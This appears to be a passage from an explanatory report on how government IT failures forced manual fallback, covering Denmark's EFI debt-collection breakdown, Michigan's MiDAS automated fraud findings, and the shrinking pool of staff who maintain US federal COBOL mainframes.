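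Some claims had no reliable expiry date, so SKAT, the Danish tax authority, gave them an invented one, 30 April 2014. It expected EFI, its debt collection system, to handle expiry automatically by then. EFI was not ready, and staff had to check the dates themselves. Transferring the claims added new errors by duplicating some and recording the original amount of others instead of the balance still owed.

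EFI also depended on other software that did not work properly. The vehicle register had problems sending reminders, and unpaid vehicle tax could not be passed to EFI until a reminder had gone out. By mid-September 2014, SKAT had sent 280,000 of the late reminders, and 100,000 debtors had paid a total of 250 million kroner in response.

The manual work that followed was mostly an effort to stop claims from lapsing. An EFI function meant to interrupt expiry did not work as planned, so staff had to protect 919,000 claims in the second half of 2014 and faced another 1,327,000 in the first half of 2015. From September 2014, SKAT put 80% of its collection staff's time into fixing such problems. The remaining 20% of the department's roughly 1,200 staff-years left the equivalent of about 240 people to collect debts for the whole country. Claims worth about 1.3 billion kroner still lapsed by mistake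 in 2014, nearly 900 million of it unpaid tax, according to DKNYT's *85 mio. kr. kommunal gæld forældet*, a news report on a SKAT status note.

Ordinary collection shrank as well. The number of people with wage deductions fell from almost 90,000 in April 2013 to about 72,000 in January 2014, then recovered to about 81,000 by May. Bailiff actions fell by 28% between 2012 and 2013. SKAT also let its contract with the credit register expire in July 2013, intending to consider a new one once EFI was fully running. It had reported 5,283 debtors to the register in 2012 and none in 2014.

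The government ordered a review of EFI in December 2014. The consultancy Accenture examined the software, while Kammeradvokaten, the law firm that advises the Danish state, examined whether the system's actions were legal. On 8 September 2015 Skatteministeriet told parliament that the lawyers had concluded SKAT had to stop all automatic collection at once, because errors in the system meant it was collecting unlawfully or risked doing so.

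Some errors were in how EFI treated debtors. For example, it could keep deducting from a debtor's wages after the person owed nothing, or act without first hearing the debtor's side. Others were in the debt records, so SKAT could not always tell whether a claim was still valid. Correcting the program would have fixed only the first kind.

Suppliers and outside advisers had warned SKAT's IT department that EFI might not be ready to launch, but Skatteministeriet found that the department had not passed the warnings to SKAT's director. Accenture and the lawyers concluded that repairing the system would be extremely difficult, and the government abandoned it.

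However, SKAT could not turn EFI off, because the remaining manual collection relied on it. Rigsrevisionen (2017) described collection since September 2015 as manual work with support from selected parts of EFI. One part, the debtor module, continued to receive and store claims, so manual collection still depended on records in the system it was replacing.

### Sorting 20.5 million claims

The face value of the debt was 74.2 billion kroner in August 2015, compared with about 950 billion that SKAT collected in taxes and duties each year. Many debtors had little or no ability to pay, so the ministry put the real value at 33.5 billion. Accenture and the lawyers used samples to sort the claims by how sure SKAT could be that they were valid.

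| Group | Claims, millions | Face value, billion kr. | Real value, billion kr. | Estimated chance of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found valid | 3.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 99% |
| Software can settle validity | 9.1 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 98% |
| Only manual review can settle validity | 7.5 | 34.3 | 14.0 | 81% |
| In insolvency or estate proceedings | 0.3 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 85% |

Skatteministeriet said that staff could not review all 20.5 million claims. A rough calculation shows the difficulty even for the 7.5 million that software could not settle. If a caseworker needed half an hour for each claim and worked 1,500 hours a year, the job would take

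7,500,000 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500 = 2,500 staff-years

That is more than two years' work for the entire collection staff, with nobody left to collect anything.

Most of these claims were tiny, however. Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015), the ministry's report on EFI, states that about 6.6 million had a real value of 2,000 kroner or less, with an average of 316 kroner. The other 930,000 claims held 85% of the value, and reviewing them at the same pace would take about 310 staff-years.

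The ministry planned to review some of the uncertain claims manually and write off the rest. It expected these write-offs to cover claims with a real value of several billion kroner. The government also proposed a law to suspend the expiry of claims under collection for three years.

### Staff, money and the replacement system

The 2015 plan gave debt collection 350 extra staff-years. The ministry described the money as reversing planned cuts of 315 staff-years and adding 35. A later investment plan from Skatteministeriet set aside about 1.8 billion kroner up to 2020, mainly for staff and new software, and added about 350 caseworkers.

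The staffing figures below come from Skatteministeriet's *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315* (2017), a minister's written answer to parliament. The ministry warned that reorganisations make the years hard to compare. The audit office's figure of about 1,200 staff-years for 2014 evidently uses a broader definition.

| Year | Collection staff-years | Uncollected debt at year end, billion kr. | Claims lost or written off |
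|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,111 | 79.0 | – |
| 2012 | 1,058 | 80.4 | – |
| 2013 | 1,039 | 65.2 (new counting method) | 2.3 billion kr., expected write-off |
| 2014 | 938 | 70.8 | 1.3 billion kr., lapsed by mistake |
| 2015 | 886 | 71.9 (June) | – |
| 2016 | 926 | – | – |
| 2017 | 1,050 (January to April) | – | – |
| 2018 | – | about 118 | – |

Recorded debt fell in 2013 mostly because SKAT stopped counting about 14 billion kroner of tax that people were still disputing. The debt figures up to June 2015 are in 2015 prices.

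Staffing fell by 20% between 2011 and 2015, far less than the cut to Canada's pay advisors. The ministry reversed most of the cut by early 2017, yet the debt rose by about 44 billion kroner between August 2015 and the end of 2018, or roughly 13 billion a year. Creditors send in about 20 billion kroner of new claims a year. The new debt agency, Gældsstyrelsen, which had taken over collection by 2018, collected 7.15 billion that year, according to its annual report, *Årsberetning 2018*. The difference between new claims and collections accounts for almost all of the growth.

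The replacement system, PSRM, is an American product for tax authorities. In September 2016 parliament's finance committee approved 1.1 billion kroner to buy, develop and run it until 2019. The ministry expected to finish it by the end of 2018 and to connect all creditors by mid-2019. By August 2019 it had connected 47 of about 800 creditors, some only partly. Rigsrevisionen's *Udvikling af det nye inddrivelsessystem og tilslutning af fordringshavere* (2019), an audit of the project, found that the system could not yet support seizures of property and was unstable even with a small number of claims. The system's errors created more manual work. The total cost reached about 1.3 billion kroner in 2020 prices.

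The parts of the function came back at very different speeds.

| What recovered | When | Time since the 2015 shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Collection staff above the 2013 level | Early 2017 | About a year and a half |
| Receipts above the level before the shutdown | By 2017 | About two years |
| New system collecting for its first creditors | By early 2019 | More than three years |
| 96% of creditors fully connected | 2024 | About nine years |
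| The tax account for businesses connected | Expected in 2026 or 2027 | Eleven to twelve years |

The last two rows come from Rigsrevisionen's 2024 follow-up, which noted that about a third of all public debt originates in the tax account. The auditors criticised the ministry because its own systems were still among those not connected. Connecting a creditor deals mainly with its new claims, so the ministry then has to move the old ones, along with their errors, out of EFI's debtor module.

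### What money could not restore

Denmark could hire caseworkers within months, but they had to work with records that nobody fully understood. SKAT ran close to 200 systems, many of them poorly documented. Skatteministeriet admitted that the IT suppliers held most of the knowledge of how the systems' data and procedures fitted together. A new employee could learn the law on debt collection but might find that no colleague had ever known why two systems recorded different amounts for the same debt.

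Correcting the records was the slowest work. Gældsstyrelsen (2019) described its caseworkers checking by hand whether debts were valid and whether the data contained errors. An error could make an expired debt look new, or leave a bankrupt company listed as a debtor. By December 2019 a targeted clean-up had made 325,000 claims worth 4.1 billion kroner ready for lawful collection. These claims averaged about 12,600 kroner, nearly three times the average for the uncertain claims of 2015, which suggests that the agency dealt with larger claims first.

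In the 2021–22 session, Skatteministeriet told parliament that the recovery was harder than it had assumed. Besides the expired claims that it could blame on EFI, large parts of the debt contained data errors. SKAT had carried some of these errors over from its older systems. Staff with time to check the records before 2013 might have found them while the people who made the entries still worked there.

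Hiring more staff cannot recover a debt that has lapsed. A law can suspend the limitation period for the remaining claims, which makes it the cheapest emergency measure in the Danish case, but it leaves debtors uncertain for longer. Compensation from the supplier also recovered little. The ministry sued the IT company KMD for 692 million kroner and settled for 200 million, half of it as discounts on other contracts, according to DKNYT's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system*.

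### Did better software end the crisis?

There is some evidence that Denmark recovered by building a better system and that the return to manual work was only a stopgap. People working by hand could not keep up with the 20 billion kroner of new claims arriving each year, and in 2018 most debts still faced no action except deduction from tax refunds. Software could also settle the validity of 9.1 million old claims, which would have taken caseworkers years.

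Uncollected debt was already growing before EFI launched, rising in constant prices from 56.0 billion kroner in 2006 to 80.4 billion in 2012. Benedikte Kiær, the mayor of Helsingør, argued in 2015 that municipalities had been far more effective and wanted the task back, as DKNYT's *Kommuner vil overtage SKATs gældsopkrævning* reported. The increase after SKAT took over fits her account, but interest and debtors' ability to pay also affect the total, so the increase does not show that local collectors would have done better.

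The timing does not fit the claim that the new system, PSRM, ended the crisis. Receipts averaged about 600 million kroner a month in 2018, up from 450 to 500 million before the shutdown, but PSRM was collecting for very few creditors in 2018. Gældsstyrelsen attributes about 2.4 billion of that year's 7.15 billion kroner to a campaign aimed at companies and business owners with substantial debts. The rest was not all collected manually, since some receipts came from deductions supported by software. The pre-shutdown receipts were also a low baseline, because SKAT had already been struggling with EFI for two years.

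As in the hypothetical claims office, a small manual team in debt collection is useful because it can choose which claims to take, but it must also know which debts are still valid. In 2013, a few hundred people who could do both would have helped SKAT more than a much larger number trained only to operate EFI. They could have sampled the old records before the transfer and checked whether EFI's first wage deductions were lawful, which might have revealed the unlawful collection before it had gone on for two years. But EFI was SKAT's only collection system after August 2013, so even if they had found the problem quickly, SKAT would have had only EFI's records and no older system to return to.

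## Michigan's unemployment agency: fraud decisions without human review

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who lose their jobs and recovers overpayments. From October 2013 to August 2015, its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), issued about 40,000 fraud findings without an official deciding any of them. The agency later withdrew 85% of these findings. It also withdrew 44% of the fraud findings in cases it had passed to an investigator.

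In Canada and Denmark, missing software functions left staff with piles of manual work that managers could see. In Michigan, MiDAS closed cases itself, and no one could tell a wrong decision from a right one without reopening the file.

### Staff cuts a year before the launch

In August 2012 the agency had about 1,200 staff, including temporary workers hired during the recession, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). It then cut 177 part-time temporary workers and 255 permanent employees, leaving about 800 staff, according to Wyant's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (2012). The agency expected to save $35 million a year. In August it answered fewer than one in ten of the more than a million calls it received.

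Officials attributed these cuts to a drop in federal money for running the benefits system, which falls when claims fall. Michigan's caseload had halved since 2009, and CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that about half the states were adjusting their staff because of reduced federal funding, so the explanation is plausible. The cuts superficially resemble Canada's because Michigan had signed the main software contract in August 2011, and its tender had asked for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". Whatever the motive, the agency launched MiDAS with about a third fewer people than a year earlier, and at least one of those who left was an examiner, the official who decides claims.

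### From a mismatch to a debt

A case usually began when an employer's report did not match what a claimant had told the agency. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes what happened next.

1. MiDAS flagged the mismatch and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. The software treated silence as deliberate fraud. It did the same with certain answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
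3. MiDAS recorded a fraud finding, usually at night, and ended any benefits still in payment.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

Fraud, unlike a mistake, requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of judging. The agency had given its software contractor, FAST Enterprises, "logic trees" (fixed sequences of questions that end in a decision), and the software followed them.

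Many of the mismatches were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The employer reports $7,800, which averages $600 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks without work. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice saying she had earned $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. It put the overpayment at $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824.

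The software also accused people long after they had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo's ended in June 2013. The questionnaire reached her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 and a $28,380 penalty.

### How the errors came to light

Lawyers who represented claimants noticed the pattern first. Steve Gray, who ran a University of Michigan project that helped unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that judges dismissed almost every fraud case he had seen reach a hearing. The agency often conceded at that point that it had no evidence. He and a colleague sent a report to the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment agencies.

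FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that, according to a February 2016 state audit, judges had upheld the agency in 8% of appealed fraud cases. They had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%, so not everyone in those cases was cleared of fraud. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

Appeals were a strong check on the cases that reached them, but few did. The agency later counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that were settled on appeal and 62,784 that were never appealed, so judges saw about 7% of the findings. Some of the accused first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

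The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The court also wrote that the federal Labor Department told her in September 2015 that an automated system may not make such decisions. She replied that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November 2015. Nobody in authority had planned a check that would have caught the problem earlier, and the staff alerts that ended the automatic decisions came about 22 months after the system's launch.

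### Two years of re-examination

The agency's own employees re-examined the cases, partly under pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. Working with the Labor Department, they began with cases that the computer alone had decided. In January 2017 the agency agreed to also review cases that staff had helped decide. The employees finished in August 2017, two years after the shutdown and almost four years after the first decisions.

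| Review | Cases | Number re-examined | Fraud findings withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Decided by the computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim report, May 2017 | Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final report, August 2017 | Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final report, August 2017 | Flagged by the computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

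The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the last two come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Overall, the agency withdrew about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, and set out to refund $20.8 million. Many accounts give 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but that figure covers only the first batch. If that batch is part of the 40,195 computer decisions, the agency withdrew about 74% of the rest.

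A claimant whose fraud finding was withdrawn may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. It also withdrew cases that relied on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do, so some findings were withdrawn for lack of evidence. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions, and may have upheld findings that an outsider would have rejected.

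### What the 44% says about checking

The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out claimants whom investigators had cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of errors among the findings that staff allowed to stand. The apparent halving of the error rate with human involvement does not account for the errors that staff caught.

The 44% figure is therefore compatible with very different performances by investigators. Suppose 85 of every 100 referred cases were wrong, as with the automated ones, and investigators upheld all 15 sound cases. For 44% of the cases they upheld to be wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 wrong cases and upheld the other 12. Alternatively, the agency may have referred stronger cases, such as those in which the claimant had replied, and investigators may have corrected almost nothing. Nobody has published the number of cases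 that investigators cleared, so it is impossible to choose between these explanations.

"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. In the case of Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, an employee typed old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later, the software changed their status from awaiting a decision to closed. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's cases, but her file recorded automatic changes within seconds of one another, between 8 pm and 1 am. If the agency counted files like these as referred to an investigator, part of the 44% reflects the software's errors.

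Staff were far more active in Michelle Davison's case, but the result was no better. Employees' names appear beside every step but one. The post office returned a notice as undeliverable, and Davison gave the agency a new address by phone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding 17 days later. She won an appeal in May 2017. Anyone who read the whole file could have seen that she might never have received the questions. It is unclear whether the examiners overlooked this because of automation bias or haste, or thought it did not matter.

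Roughly 9,900 fraud findings that had some form of human involvement were reversed on a second review. This high number is evidence that the agency's capacity to check cases was weak, but it is a poor measure of how weak, because staff in the second review contacted more claimants and no longer had to accept averaged wages.

### Lawsuits and settlements

A federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, led to the earliest general remedy when the parties settled in early 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as codifying the practices adopted after August 2015. The state also agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review its past findings.

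Compensation took much longer. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested on time, but it still took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings void, and it then returned his money. The courts spent years deciding whether claimants in his class action had sued in time and whether they could seek damages from the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can claim damages for violations of the state constitution if they have no other adequate remedy, and sent the case back to the lower court. The case ended in a settlement after claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), the university's science and technology policy programme.

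In the *Cahoo* case, the courts considered whether individuals could be liable. The district court allowed claims to proceed against Moffett-Massey, another senior official and two contractors. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the state's use of the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

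The agency kept using MiDAS for other work. In 2023 it signed a contract with Deloitte to replace the system, and the replacement was still under way in November 2025.

### Bad rules or missing reviewers

Bad rules explain many of the errors, because they bound staff as well as the software. Employees who decided fraud cases applied the same logic trees, so an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud whoever handled it. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the interim report, attributes 72% of the reversals in staff-involved cases to wage averaging, which the Labor Department had since disallowed. An investigator who followed the practice faithfully would have been wrong each time. Without the averaging cases, the share of findings withdrawn falls from 47.5% to about 13%:

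6,872 × 0.28 ÷ 14,454 ≈ 13%

An attentive reviewer could have prevented some of the remaining errors even under the old rules. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 5%, it found no overpayment, and there can be no fraud without one. Together these groups total nearly 1,400 cases.

Bad data may have contributed too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a data import fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the relevant facts. A person reviewing the file might have noticed what was missing.

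The district court noted that the system before MiDAS gave claimants specific facts and required human discretion. The consultancy CSG, which advised the agency on MiDAS, had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the finding was too harsh on the claimant, and it recommended changing that culture. The staff's reluctance had worked as an informal check, and MiDAS removed it.

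CSG proposed that the software suggest a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager's approval required only if the examiner disagreed. The agency did not adopt even this review, which would probably have caught some errors, although disagreeing would have taken examiners more work than agreeing.

Others in the agency saw parts of the problem but could not act on it. Stephen Geskey, the head of its policy unit, testified that he recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the collections department had no power to stop a collection. When a caller disputed a fraud finding, her staff told the person to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit prepared files for the state's lawyers but had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid.

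Too few staff is a weaker explanation than too little authority. If a proper investigation took three hours and an examiner worked 1,500 hours a year, the 40,195 computer decisions would have needed

40,195 × 3 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 80 staff-years

or about 44 people over the 22 months, roughly 5.5% of the 800 staff who remained after the layoffs. This leaves out flagged cases that never became fraud findings, but even twice as many examiners would have been affordable for an agency of that size. Leaving them out was a design choice written into the tender.

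Most of the errors in cases that staff handled thus came from the wrong rules, and the agency went on making them for so long because no one had both the knowledge and the power to reject a finding. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer. The ban would have covered the 40,195 automated decisions, but an examiner who averaged a claimant's wages and signed the result might well have complied with it.

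## US government mainframes and the retirement of those who understand them

Michigan's staff could not overrule their software, and at some other US agencies the programs are so old that few employees can still read them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, and the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, rely on systems that date from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Manual fallback at these agencies depends on programmers as well as caseworkers, because when a payment looks wrong, someone has to know what the program did and be able to change it.

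### Mainframes, COBOL and undocumented changes

A mainframe is a large central computer built to process huge numbers of records reliably, such as a nation's tax accounts. Government programmers wrote much of their mainframe software in COBOL, a language for business records introduced in 1960, and some in assembly language, which spells out each step the processor takes and is much harder to read.

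US government mainframes run legacy systems, which are old systems still in use and often written in a language few people now know. The machines are usually modern. One IRS tax system began running in 1965, but its oldest hardware is a year old.

The software is hard to maintain because programmers have been changing it for decades. Suppose that in 1978 lawmakers exempt a small group of widows from a pension reduction. A programmer records the exemption by entering a spare value, 7, in the field for the claimant's region, and nobody documents the change. Thirty years later, a new programmer finds an instruction to skip the reduction for region 7. There is no region 7, so the line looks like a mistake, but deleting it would reduce the widows' pensions.

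A government payment system pays correctly partly because certain long-serving maintainers know which lines of code to leave alone, which programs share a field, and what to run again after a failure. An equipment inventory therefore leaves out part of what the system needs to work. In a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal (2025), the IT consultant Kresimir Mudrovcic, whose team spends months reading such code, compared the work to archaeology.

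### New Jersey in April 2020

New Jersey's unemployment agency received about 9,000 claims in the week ending 14 March 2020. As businesses closed because of Covid-19, it received about 116,000 the next week and 206,000 the week after, according to Government Technology's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders*. On 4 April Governor Phil Murphy said the state needed not only health workers but also volunteers who knew COBOL, because some of its systems were more than 40 years old. The Register (2020) quoted him asking how the state had reached the point where it "literally needed cobalt programmers".

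New Jersey's unemployment system crashed, the phone lines jammed and the online application confused people, according to WPG Talk Radio's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID*. By early April, people had filed more than 362,000 claims in two weeks and the state had not paid half of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch*. Some of those claims were only days old and not yet late, but at the rate of early March, 362,000 claims were 40 weeks' work.

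COBOL was mostly not the cause, although the appeal for programmers made it look that way. New Jersey hired no COBOL developers in the end. In *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), the software company Ad Hoc blamed web forms that could not handle the volume and an architecture not designed for a surge. Bill Hinshaw, a COBOL specialist interviewed by PBS, blamed the states for failing to maintain and upgrade their systems, and pointed out that most organisations still use the language. An estimated 95% of cash machine transactions depend on it. Ad Hoc and Hinshaw both had services to sell, but Ad Hoc had an interest in replacing old systems and Hinshaw in keeping them, so their agreement carries some weight.

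The system's age mattered more when the state wanted to change it. Web engineers can fix a website that collapses under load, but any change to how the mainframe calculates or pays a benefit requires someone who knows that program. The state had to wait until the crisis slowed to upgrade the system, according to Governing's *Antiquated Computer System Hobbled by Flood of New Jobless Claims*.

Volunteers could not easily fill this gap, because a newcomer who knows COBOL can read the line about region 7 but has no way of knowing about the widows. IEEE Spectrum described Hasnain Attarwala, a 30-year-old student of mainframe computing who offered to help and collected the names of other students. On 9 April he was still waiting to hear whether the state needed him.

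Other states had very few maintainers. My TechDecisions reported that Colorado had one full-time programmer maintaining its unemployment system before the pandemic, that Rhode Island had three who knew COBOL, and that many such systems had no documentation. Colorado had been only months from moving to a new system. Connecticut was recruiting jointly with three other states, so New Jersey was competing for the same few people.

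Clerks could not have replaced the software either. If each handled ten claims a day, the pace assumed earlier for the hypothetical agency, the 206,000 claims of a single week would have required 4,120 clerks, compared with 180 for a normal week. The useful fallback would have been a few people able to find the most urgent claims and pay them outside the queue.

### Core systems at the IRS and Social Security

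The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to modernise. In its July 2025 report, *Information Technology*, GAO ranked the 69 systems they named and identified the 11 in greatest need. These were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages.

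Two of the 11 systems belong to the IRS. One holds the tax accounts of businesses, runs on assembly language and costs $332 million a year. The other is written in COBOL and has 75,000 users. It sends notices to taxpayers and shows the status of refunds. The Social Security Administration has none of the 11 but named three systems for the longer list. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons.

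| System | Age in years | Oldest hardware | Agency's date for finishing modernisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, business tax accounts | 59 | 1 year | None |
| IRS, notices and refund status | 51 | 6 months | None |
| Social Security, oldest of three | 50 | 4 years | 2027 or later |
| Social Security, second oldest | 43 | 3 years | Reported complete in January 2025, yet still on the list |
| Social Security, newest of three | 39 | 4 years | 2035 or later |

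Progress has been slow across the government. GAO drew up a similar list of the ten most critical systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had replaced three of them. The IRS estimated that modernising the business tax accounts would cost $549 million, while an independent estimate came to $1.25 billion. IRS officials thought the higher figure assumed too large a project.

The number of people who still maintain these programs is harder to establish. In 2018, GAO warned that two core IRS systems faced significant risks from a shortage of people with critical skills. In 2025, it described the supply of COBOL and assembly programmers as dwindling but gave no headcount. The best available measure is the total number of IT staff.

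The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reported in its *Snapshot Report* (2026) that 31,273 people left the IRS or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the agency's workforce. The IT department lost 2,497 people, or 29%, and the agency moved another 1,143 to the chief operating officer's staff, which together reduced the department by 42%. TIGTA used IRS records and did not validate them.

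The loss was probably worse for legacy systems because so many older employees left. The IRS lost 13,713 employees aged 55 or older, 40% of that group. The government had encouraged them to leave by offering months of pay to those who resigned and by temporarily lowering the age and years of service needed to retire. TIGTA does not say how many of them were mainframe programmers, but knowledge of a language that universities have largely stopped teaching is likely to be concentrated in that age group. The agency later invited back 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation, and 422 had returned by January 2026.

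### What the departures changed in the 2026 filing season

The effects so far have been limited. According to GAO, an internal IRS report in December 2025 warned that critical technology systems would not be ready when the filing season opened. The IRS still processed about 98% of the 177 million returns it received, roughly the same share as the year before. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* reported that Frank Bisignano, who runs both the IRS and Social Security, told senators that the season was the most successful in history and that staff cuts had not harmed operations.

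Delays in processing paper returns are evidence against the second claim. GAO found in August 2026 that paper returns took longer to process because the IRS lacked the staff to update some IT systems. The average time exceeded the IRS's limit of 13 working days for individual paper returns, FedScoop reported. The IRS was short of experienced employees who handle IT purchasing, according to MeriTalk, so the delay is evidence of lost administrative knowledge but little evidence about the mainframe programmers. A GAO official said that the IRS could not easily replace its departed senior IT staff and that junior staff took over their tasks, according to Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*.

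A single filing season is a weak test of whether an agency can still maintain its old code, because a program that worked last year will usually work this year if nobody changes it. Agencies need people who understand the code when Congress changes the tax law, when a file is corrupted or when a replacement is due to go live. The IRS did have to implement new tax law for 2026 and managed to do so, which suggests that enough of these people remained for that job. It is unclear how much other work they postponed to do it.

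The Social Security Administration also lost more than 7,500 workers in the first 12 months of the Trump administration, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. By January 2026 the agency had fewer employees than at any time since 1967. The Center, a research group critical of the cuts, counted staff across the whole agency, so its figures do not show how many programmers left.

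The Social Security Administration's own account, *A Year of Progress* (2026), is much more favourable. It describes a website that used to be down for 29 hours a week, shorter waits, and a backlog of disability claims that fell from 1.27 million to 853,000. Claimants would notice these improvements. But as New Jersey found, a website and the mainframe behind it can have separate problems, and a better website does not show that anyone understands the old code better.

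### The plan to move Social Security off COBOL within months

In March 2025, WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then associated with Elon Musk, was assembling a team to move all of Social Security's systems off COBOL. The team was to migrate them to a newer language such as Java within a few months. WIRED's sources were anonymous, and the Social Security Administration did not immediately comment.

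The Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016. The code issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates benefits. A former senior technologist at the agency told WIRED that even minor changes could cause failures across several programs. More than 65 million people were receiving benefits. Another technologist there worried less about wrong amounts than about "not paying someone at all and not knowing about it".

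A rough calculation shows how little time the plan allowed for checking. If an expert could check 100 lines of translated code an hour and worked 1,500 hours a year, 60 million lines would need

60,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,500) = 400 staff-years

To finish in six months, the agency would have needed 800 such experts, all of whom understood the old programs. Some of the code is probably obsolete or duplicated, which would reduce the number, but work other than reading the code would raise it, as the IRS's experience shows. The IRS wants to convert part of the Individual Master File, its record of personal tax accounts. That part has only about 200,000 lines of assembly code, according to Federal News Network, and experts could read it in little more than one staff-year at the same pace. Yet the IRS has been trying to replace the file since 2000, and its first attempt failed, according to the Tax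 Policy Center.

The months-long plan soon gave way to a slower one. Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles* cites an April 2025 Bloomberg report that Social Security was planning a three-year, $1 billion upgrade assisted by AI. If work began that year, the upgrade would be due in 2028, so the lack of a finished system in 2026 does not mean the plan failed. Its current state is unclear. DOGE's influence outlasted the first deadline because members of its team took permanent jobs at the agency, some as its top technology officials, according to ProPublica's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*.

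Estimates of how long Social Security needs to modernise its systems are hard to reconcile. In February 2025 the agency told GAO that modernising just one of its legacy systems would take ten years or more. In March DOGE was reportedly aiming to replace all of the agency's COBOL within months, and in April the plan allowed three years.

### Why replacement needs the people who are leaving

Agencies often justify replacing a legacy system on the grounds that its maintainers will soon retire. But those maintainers have to do much of the replacement work. They find the rules in the old program and work out which come from law, which from habit, and which are mistakes. They choose test cases, including the rare ones. While the old and new systems run in parallel, they explain why the results differ. They also have to keep the old system running until the cutover and update it each time the law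 changes.

The last of these tasks cannot wait, so departures fall hardest on the replacement. Imagine a team of 20 maintainers, 12 of whom are fully occupied with repairs and new legislation. The other eight work on a replacement that needs 40 staff-years of their knowledge, so it takes

40 ÷ 8 = 5 years

If five people retire at the start, 12 are still needed for the old system and only three remain for the new one:

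40 ÷ 3 ≈ 13 years

With a quarter of the team gone, the replacement project takes more than two and a half times as long, and others will have retired before it is finished. Recruits would help eventually, but experienced staff would first have to take more time away from the project to train them.

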